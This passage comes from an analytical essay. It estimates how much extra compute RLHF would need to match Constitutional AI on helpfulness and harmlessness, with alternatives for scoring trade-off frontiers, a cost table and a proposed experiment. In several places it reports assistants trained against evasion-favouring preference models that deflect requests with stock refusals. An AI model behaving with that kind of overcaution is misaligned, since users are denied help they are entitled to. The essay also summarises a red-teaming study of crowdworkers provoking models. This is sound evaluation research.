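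As with a single score, $k$ doesn't depend on the choice of scale if the developer has trained old models until one matched, but it does if the estimate relies on straight lines in Elo points.

### The joint multiple, a harmlessness floor and a weighted sum

The joint multiple contains a value judgement: any shortfall on either axis is unacceptable. An old model that is 200 points more helpful than the new one but one point less harmless doesn't count as a match. This suits a developer who is choosing between scaling up the old method and adopting the new one, and can't let either quality get worse. It is misleading when one rating is noisy or a difference is too small for users to notice.

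One alternative is to set a harmlessness floor, a minimum that every model has to meet, and calculate the multiple for helpfulness alone among the models that meet it. This treats harm below the floor as unacceptable and any improvement above it as worthless. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF limits harm in a similar way. Another alternative is a weighted sum of the two ratings,

$$U=w\,h+(1-w)\,s$$

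where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. The multiple is then the factor by which the old method's compute has to grow before its best $U$ equals the new model's. A weighted sum sets a fixed rate of exchange, so enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm.

The next table applies all three measures to the same hypothetical frontier, with a floor of 60 and equal weights. The weighted sum also needs a limit on how far the recipe can move along the frontier, because on an endless line the sum would keep rising in one direction. The example therefore assumes that the old method's most helpful recipe reaches (120, 40) at $C_0$.

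| $b_s$ | Joint multiple | Floor of 60 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| −25 | 100 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| −50 | none | none | 10 |

With equal weights, the old method can match the new one's combined score even in the last row, with a model at (220, −10). That model is 100 points more helpful than the new model and 100 points less harmless, so raters judging harmlessness would prefer the new model 64 percent of the time. A developer who values the two ratings equally should be indifferent between the models, but one who wanted a safer assistant would have used ten times the compute and got a less harmless one.

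The compute multiple under a floor depends on where the developer sets the floor. When $b_s$ is zero, a floor of 90 gives a multiple of 10, the same as the joint multiple, because the new model only just meets that floor. A floor of 60 gives 2.5, and a floor of 40 gives 1, because an old model at (120, 40) already meets it. Anyone who picks the floor after seeing the results can therefore choose almost any multiple between 1 and 10.

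Part of this drop comes from holding the new model fixed while retuning the old method. If the new method's frontier is parallel to the old one and 50 points higher, a developer could also retune the new method to the floor of 60, where its helpfulness would be 180. The old method would again need ten times the compute to match it. An evaluator comparing methods should retune both, but should keep the new model fixed if the comparison is with that finished model.

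A floor suits release decisions, where company policy or a regulator has already set the limit. The limit should be on an absolute measure, such as the share of replies that reviewers judge harmful. An Elo floor of 60 only requires that raters prefer the model to the reference model at least 59 percent of the time, which is little reassurance if the reference model is harmful.

The floor can also apply either to the average or to each reply. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, only the average journey time matters, but if they fine every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Suppose one assistant always scores 1 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, while another scores 0 three quarters of the time and 4 otherwise. Both meet a limit of 1 on average harm, but only the first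 meets a limit of 2 on every reply. A weighted sum of averages doesn't distinguish them either.

According to the guide, a weighted sum fits best when the objectives have market prices, as when a company buys and sells several goods. Harmlessness has no market price, but a weighted sum can still serve a developer who has to choose among many candidate models and can say how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Wind farm operators have similar difficulty weighing power output against turbine wear, because they don't fully understand how wear affects future maintenance costs. They often use a weighted sum anyway, with weights based on their own expertise.

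The same weights can also rank models differently depending on the units. With equal weights, a compromise model at (170, 170) averages 170 Elo points, less than the 191 averaged by each of the earlier models at (382, 0) and (0, 382). When the same raters' choices are expressed as win rates against the reference model, the compromise averages 73% and the other two average 70%.

### Hypervolume and averages over many weights

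Researchers who study trade-offs between aims often score a set of models by its hypervolume. With two axes, this is the area the models dominate, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. Its main merit, according to *R2 v2* (2024), is that it is always larger for a set that covers everything another set does and more. Among common measures, only hypervolume and measures based on it have been shown to have this property.

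When neither set covers the other, the reference point can determine which set has the larger dominated area. In the rounded readings from the 2022 experiment, RL-CAI is at (110, 120) and the two RLHF models are at (100, 0) and (145, −50). Measured from (0, −100), RL-CAI dominates an area of 24,200, almost twice the 12,250 that the two RLHF models dominate together. Moving the reference point to (100, −100) reverses the order, with 2,200 for RL-CAI and 2,250 for the RLHF models. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which one set leads by 44 to 40 from one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 from another.

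Researchers choose the reference point in different ways. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which uses hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, sets it a tenth of the range below the worst score on each axis. Applied to the three models above, this rule makes RL-CAI's area about 2.5 times that of the RLHF models. *APEX* (2026), a study of image generation, uses the base model's performance as the reference point for its main results, to show how much training has added. It tests only one final model per method in that comparison, so the area measures overall improvement, not the range of available trade-offs.

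A larger area has no obvious practical meaning. As *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out, one extreme model that nobody wants can add a lot of area, while a useful model close to existing ones adds little. Estimating how much compute the old method would need to match the new method's area wouldn't solve this. The old method could reach the same area by adding models that are very helpful but also very harmful, without producing one as balanced as RL-CAI.

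The guide recommends measures based on what users value, such as expected utility, which takes a range of possible weights, finds the best available model for each, and averages the results. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expected utility needs no reference point. But it requires an assumption about how often each set of weights occurs, and a shared unit for the two ratings. It suits a developer who offers several models to customers with different priorities. For a developer who will release a single assistant under a fixed safety policy, the helpfulness multiple at that policy's floor is more useful because it excludes models the developer could never release.

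## What the published data allow one to estimate

To calculate a joint multiple for Constitutional AI, one needs the Elo gap between RL-CAI and HH RLHF at the same model size, and the rate at which HH RLHF's ratings rise with compute. The rounded readings in *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* put RL-CAI ahead by about 10 Elo points on helpfulness and 120 on harmlessness.

The slopes are harder to get because both papers with the relevant ratings show them as points on a graph, without a table of values. The Constitutional AI paper plots both ratings against model size for every method tested. An April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues has a similar graph for RLHF models and for context-distilled models, which learn to behave as if they had just read a long prompt full of helpful conversations.

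Slopes read off the plotted points with a ruler would be imprecise. The margins estimated earlier for a gap between two models were 36 points on helpfulness and 40 on harmlessness. With those margins, a slope drawn from 13 to 52 billion parameters is uncertain by 60 points per tenfold increase in parameters on helpfulness and 66 on harmlessness. Starting from 2.7 billion parameters reduces this to 28 and 31. These margins are as large as many of the slopes one might expect, so the calculation below treats the slopes as unknown and works out the multiple that each possible slope would imply.

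### Model size as a measure of compute

Training compute is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word fragment in the training text). Askell and colleagues trained seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the same 400 billion tokens, so compute in this series is proportional to size. The April 2022 models had the same specifications. Bai and colleagues don't say whether the improved pretrained models in the Constitutional AI paper were trained on the same amount of text. As long as all the new sizes were trained on equal amounts, whatever that amount was, parameter count can still stand for compute within that graph.

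As with GPT-3, though, a series of models trained on a fixed amount of text doesn't make the best use of its compute. The 13-billion model was trained on 31 tokens per parameter and the 52-billion model on fewer than 8, against a recommended 20 or so. By the formula that corrected the GPT-3 figures, the fourfold step between these two models is equivalent to only a 2.8-fold increase in well-balanced compute. Beyond 52 billion the mismatch gets worse. A model with 520 billion parameters and the same 400 billion tokens would take ten times as much compute to train as the 52-billion model, but well-balanced models could match the losses of the two with only about a threefold difference in compute. So if extending the lines on these graphs showed that HH RLHF needed a model ten times larger, the compute multiple would be nearer 3 than 10.

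### What is known about the helpfulness slope

Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons of models that were only prompted to be helpful. The Elo score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. They doubted that the two largest models were equally capable and attributed the similar scores to the raters, who had simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

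On a plateau like this, even RL-CAI's 10-point lead could look large when converted to compute. The lead is equivalent to 1.3 times as much compute if helpfulness rises by 100 points per tenfold increase in compute, but 10 times as much if it rises by only 10 points. The two cases differ only in how well the raters can tell good models apart.

Bai and colleagues describe the April 2022 lines for RLHF and context-distilled models as "roughly parallel" and write of RLHF's "large effective gains in model size". Parallel lines mean that the compute multiple of one method over another is the same at every size. They also suggest that preference training raises the ratings without changing the slope much, so a plateau for prompted models could well carry over to RLHF models.

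However, the April slope is probably too steep. Almost all the human comparisons came from conversations with models of 52 billion parameters, so the preference models had to score replies from small assistants that were unlike any in their training data. Bai and colleagues found it interesting that assistants more than fifty times smaller improved at all. If this mismatch limited the small assistants' improvement, the ratings rose with size partly because the mismatch shrank. The true slope would then be shallower, and the multiple would be larger.

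Using the April slope to convert the December gap into compute would introduce another error. Less consistent raters shrink gaps and slopes in the same proportion, so the compute multiple stays the same as long as both come from the same group. Suppose the April raters give a harmlessness slope of 100 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the less consistent December raters would have given 80. A 120-point December gap is then worth 32 times the compute, but the April slope would give 16. The two groups also followed different instructions about evasion when judging harmlessness, so even the sign of the slope might differ between them.

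### Red-teaming at three sizes

Another Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), offers a check on the harmlessness slope. In it, 324 crowdworkers tried to provoke models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they had been given. Each size came in four versions: a plain model; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a preference model rated least harmful; and an RLHF model.

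The study measured success in two ways, which gave different results for the effect of model size. When success was measured by a preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation, RLHF models became significantly harder to provoke as they grew, while the other three kinds showed little change. When workers rated from 0 to 4 how far they had got the model to misbehave, their ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model.

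The upward trend is weak evidence for a rising harmlessness rating, because the score came from the kind of preference model that had supplied the RLHF models' reward. Ganguli and colleagues note that the RLHF models should score well by design. They also matched the size of the preference model to the size of the assistant, so larger assistants were also trained against better preference models. This probably matters, given the results of the April 2022 study. Bai and colleagues trained assistants of every size against preference models of matching size and, separately, against the largest one. Training against the smaller preference models eventually gave poor results, as judged by the largest.

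Comparing models at matched sizes is arguably right for estimating a compute multiple, since a developer who scales up would enlarge both models. But then one can't tell from the trend how much of the gain came from the assistant's own size.

The workers' ratings are closer to what the Constitutional AI raters judged, and a crude conversion suggests what slope could have been detected from them. Over all the models, workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks successful. If each attack is treated as a game that either the worker or the model wins, that rate puts the model 108 Elo points ahead. A harmlessness slope of 50 points per tenfold increase in parameters would add 64 points between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters, and lower the success rate from 35 to 27 percent. With about 2,500 attacks on the smallest RLHF model and 3,100 on the largest, the margin of error on the difference in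 success rates would be about 2.5 percentage points if the attacks were independent. They weren't, since about 50 workers made 80 percent of them, but a fall of 8 percentage points would probably still have been visible.

This suggests a human-judged slope below 50, and possibly near zero, but there are reasons to doubt it. Workers may have counted smaller lapses as successes when a model resisted them, which would hide an improvement. The ratings are also noisy, which flattens any slope. Reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Agreement among them and the original workers was 0.32 for the five-point ratings and 0.49 for a simple yes or no, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

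### The multiple under different slopes

Let $b_h$ and $b_s$ again be the helpfulness and harmlessness that HH RLHF gains per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer only scales up the existing recipe, the joint multiple is

$$k=\max\left(10^{10/b_h},\;10^{120/b_s}\right)$$

provided both slopes are positive. Unless helpfulness has reached a plateau, harmlessness decides the result.

Retuning the old method could lower the multiple. A straight line through the two RLHF models loses 1.1 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness, and RL-CAI sits about 131 points above it. If that line held beyond the two models that define it, the multiple would be

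$$k=10^{\,131/(b_s+1.1\,b_h)}$$

The table uses a $b_h$ of 100 for illustration. Its third column allows for an error of 40 points either way in the harmlessness gap.

| Harmlessness gained per tenfold compute ($b_s$) | Same recipe | Same recipe, gap of 80 to 160 | Retuned recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +150 | 6.3 | 3.4 to 12 | 3.2 |
| +100 | 16 | 6.3 to 40 | 4.2 |
| +50 | 250 | 40 to 1,600 | 6.5 |
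| 0 | none | none | 15 |
| −50 | none | none | 140 |

The red-teaming evidence suggests that the lower half of the table is more realistic. In those cases, the same recipe would need at least 40 times the compute to catch up, or could not catch up with any amount.

The retuned multiples look more moderate, but they depend on recipes that nobody has tried. When $b_s$ is zero, the matching recipe would start 108 points less helpful than HH RLHF and 120 points more harmless. The line is based on two models only 45 points apart in helpfulness. It also assumes that raters who marked down evasive replies would rate a more cautious version of HH RLHF as more harmless, yet their ratings of the actual HH RLHF model fell as it trained. If extra caution would only have produced more stock refusals, the line bends down in the range the calculation uses, and the multiple is larger or doesn't exist. A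 better-tuned HH RLHF model might instead sit above the line, which would lower the multiple, so the last column is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The estimate is much smaller if one asks how little compute RL-CAI would need to match HH RLHF. RL-CAI leads by 120 points on harmlessness but only 10 on helpfulness. If its helpfulness also changes by 100 points per tenfold change in compute, a developer could shrink it by a factor of 1.3 before it became less helpful than HH RLHF. Given the margin of 36 points on the helpfulness gap, the factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.9. A factor below 1 would mean that RL-CAI had to be the larger model.

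This version of the multiple doesn't use the old method's harmlessness slope, so it is the only one with a usable range. It also suits a different need. A developer who is satisfied with HH RLHF's ratings would save little or nothing by switching to Constitutional AI, while one who wants RL-CAI's harmlessness might not be able to get it from HH RLHF at any model size. Retuning RL-CAI to trade some of its spare harmlessness for helpfulness would increase the saving. If this trade-off had the same slope as HH RLHF's and RL-CAI's ratings rose at the same rates, the multiple would equal the figures in the last column. But one run per variant doesn't show how much harmlessness RL-CAI would lose for a given gain in helpfulness.

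The multiple may also change with scale. The AI labels in RL-CAI come from a model that judges harm better as it grows, while the quality of the human labels in HH RLHF does not depend on the assistant's size. Bai and colleagues found that their AI judges were still becoming more accurate at 52 billion parameters. RL-CAI's ratings would then rise faster with compute than HH RLHF's, and a multiple measured in 2022 would be too low for larger models.

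### The confound that matters most

The instruction to prefer less evasive replies could change the answer most, because it affects both the gap and the slope. As shown earlier, the whole 120-point gap could arise from HH RLHF being evasive in about a third of comparisons. If raters who judged harm alone saw no gap, only the 10 points of helpfulness would remain, and the same recipe would need 1.3 times the compute instead of 250 times or an unlimited amount. If the instruction accounted for half the gap, the multiple would be 16 at a slope of +50.

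The instruction could also turn the slope negative. A larger HH RLHF model should be better at recognising harmful requests. If its preference model rewards evasion, it would deflect those requests more reliably, and these raters would rate it lower. More compute would then make the old method look worse. In that case, if no amount of compute could match RL-CAI, the reason might be only that a larger model had learned a flawed reward more thoroughly, which better data could fix with almost no extra compute.

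The number of labels is another confound, and one whose effect the April 2022 study allows us to price in model size. For preference models trained on helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times10^4}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The coefficient on data is about twice the one on size, so doubling the data improves accuracy as much as making the preference model 4.4 times larger. RL-CAI may have had about four times as many harmlessness labels as HH RLHF. If the formula held for harmlessness, those extra labels would be worth a preference model 20 times larger.

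The corresponding gain in accuracy is about 2 percentage points, assuming natural logarithms. Accuracy rises so slowly with model size that even a trivial improvement is equivalent to a large multiple of model size, much as it was for InstructGPT. If the factor of 20 came from collecting more labels, a developer could also get it by collecting more labels from people.

### Matching the ratings with more computing per answer

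A developer could instead try to match the ratings by using more compute for each answer. Bai and colleagues tested this for helpfulness in April 2022. They had a context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters write 1, 4, 16 or 64 replies, and a preference model chose the best. The more replies there were to choose from, the more crowdworkers preferred the chosen one. Bai and colleagues estimate, "very roughly and heuristically", that their best RLHF models did about as well as the best of 64 replies, or better.

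Writing 64 replies and scoring each with a preference model of equal size takes about 128 times the compute of writing a single reply. By this rough comparison, the gain from RLHF over prompting alone was worth at least a 128-fold increase in compute per answer. The figure is lower for harmlessness, where Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming study found no difference in preference-model score at 52 billion parameters between the RLHF model and the one that picked from 16 replies, which takes about 32 times the compute of a single reply.

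Both figures are for RLHF against prompting. No comparable test started from HH RLHF and tried to reach RL-CAI, but the April study gives an idea of how quickly the price would climb. It found that the reward rises roughly with $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, and it puts the drift from choosing the best of $n$ replies at about $\log n$. If the Elo gain follows the same pattern, then

$$G(n)\propto\sqrt{\log n}$$

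and doubling the gain means raising $n$ to the fourth power. Suppose that picking the best of 4 replies made HH RLHF 60 points more harmless. Reaching 120 points would then take $4^4$, or 256 replies. If 60 points took 16 replies, 120 would take about 65,000.

The estimate also depends on which preference model chooses among the replies. HH RLHF's preference model is probably biased towards evasion, so it would tend to choose the best-worded refusal to engage. Ganguli and colleagues found that their models that chose from 16 replies were the hardest to provoke into harmful replies, but tended to be harmless by being evasive. Such replies lose under the December instructions. RL-CAI's preference model would choose better, but a developer who used it would already be using most of Constitutional AI. The inference route can therefore estimate how much compute RLHF's gain is worth, but not how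 much Constitutional AI's improvement on RLHF is worth.

### What Constitutional AI costs to run

Bai and colleagues report how many texts each step of Constitutional AI involved but not how much compute it used, so the estimate below needs some assumptions. It assumes a model with 52 billion parameters pretrained on 400 billion tokens, as in the earlier series. Each conversation with its reply counts as 1,000 tokens, close to the 1,024-token context limit of most of the April preference models. Critiques, revisions and AI verdicts count as 2,000 tokens each, because their prompts also included worked examples. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing or generating it.

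| Step | Number | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques and revisions | 731,324 pairs | 0.24% |
| First answers and helpful samples | 453,423 | 0.04% |
| Supervised training on the results | 1,001,916 answers | 0.25% |
| Pairs of replies and AI verdicts | 182,831 | 0.06% |
| Preference-model training on those pairs | 182,831 | 0.09% |
| Final reinforcement learning | 1,283,569 prompts | 1.6% |

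The last row assumes one pass through the prompts. It includes writing each reply, scoring it, comparing it with the starting model and making four training updates, the highest number used in the April study. HH RLHF needs this stage too, so it doesn't count as extra compute. But Constitutional AI also needs a finished helpful-only model to write and revise the first answers, and training that model takes another run of about the same size. The extra compute is about 2.3 percent of pretraining compute, including 0.7 percentage points for the constitutional steps.

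If all the assumed lengths were doubled, the extra compute would still be less than 5 percent. Generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does, so the overhead in machine time would be higher than the operation count implies. Even so, the overhead lowers a multiple of 16 to about 15.6, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about the slopes. A real improvement of even 10 percent in effective compute would offset it.

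The compute multiple leaves out the human time that Constitutional AI saves. The method replaced tens of thousands of human judgements about harm with computation that used less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and Bai and colleagues also wanted to avoid collecting new labels each time they changed the objective. The method saves this time whether or not it moved the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness.

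### A test that would give a number

A direct estimate requires testing both methods at several model sizes, and few such tests exist. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tested Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Its researchers knew of no work detailing how well the method performs on smaller models. The 2022 paper's graph of results by model size includes some smaller models, but it shows only one training recipe for each method.

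An adequate test would use five pretrained models whose compute rises in equal steps over a factor of 100, each with a sensible balance of parameters and text. Both methods would start from these models, the old method at all five sizes and Constitutional AI at the three smallest. Each method would use five different weights on harmlessness at each size, which makes 40 assistants. The old method could use up to 100 times as much compute as the smallest constitutional models, so the researchers could look for a match instead of extrapolating to one. If no larger model matched, the researchers could report that the multiple was above 100 or didn't exist. Repeating the search from the second and third sizes would show whether the multiple changes with scale.

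The human and AI labels should follow the same written principles and be equal in number, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Both methods would also start from the same supervised stage, to isolate the effect of AI labels. A second baseline, without that stage, would let one estimate what Constitutional AI as a whole is worth in compute.

Each constitutional assistant should get its labels from a model of its own size. If a large model labels replies for a small one, the small one benefits from pretraining that isn't counted in its compute. For the same reason, preference models should grow with the assistants in the main comparison. A few extra runs should hold preference model size fixed, to separate its effect from that of assistant size, since the red-teaming study combined the two. The researchers also need to collect fresh replies at every size, so that small assistants don't learn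 from comparisons between large assistants' replies.

One group of raters would judge all 40 assistants, again rating harm and evasiveness separately, so that analysts could calculate a multiple with and without credit for explaining a refusal. The raters would need to be able to notice differences between large models, or helpfulness scores would level off as they did for Askell and colleagues. Specialists should handle requests where harm depends on technical accuracy. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their crowdworkers could judge instructions for explosives or drugs, and none of their workers attacked the models' ability to write code, one of the main uses of current assistants.

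The number of comparisons is manageable. Suppose the harmlessness slope is the same for all five weights, and the researchers want to estimate it to within 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. Each assistant then needs about 370 independent comparisons, by the standard-error formula used earlier. Because each comparison involves two assistants, all 40 assistants together need 7,400, slightly fewer than the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022. Measuring helpfulness would take another 7,400. Taking one comparison from each conversation, instead of about four, would make the comparisons closer to independent.

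Estimating the slope to within 10 points is precise enough if the slope is steep. With a gap of 120 points and a slope of 100, that error puts the multiple between 12 and 22. With a slope of 30, the same error would put it between 1,000 and a million, and the researchers should then report the gap that remains at the largest size they trained.

Most of the compute goes to pretraining. Under the assumptions above, five runs of RLHF on the largest model would take about 8 percent as much compute as pretraining it. A group that can't do the pretraining itself could use a family of open models, provided the developer has published how much text each size was trained on and didn't train the small ones to imitate the large ones. Small models alone wouldn't be enough, though. Bai and colleagues found that preference training affected the test scores of small and large models in opposite ways, so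 they warned that work on small models only "could lead to erroneous conclusions" about larger ones.
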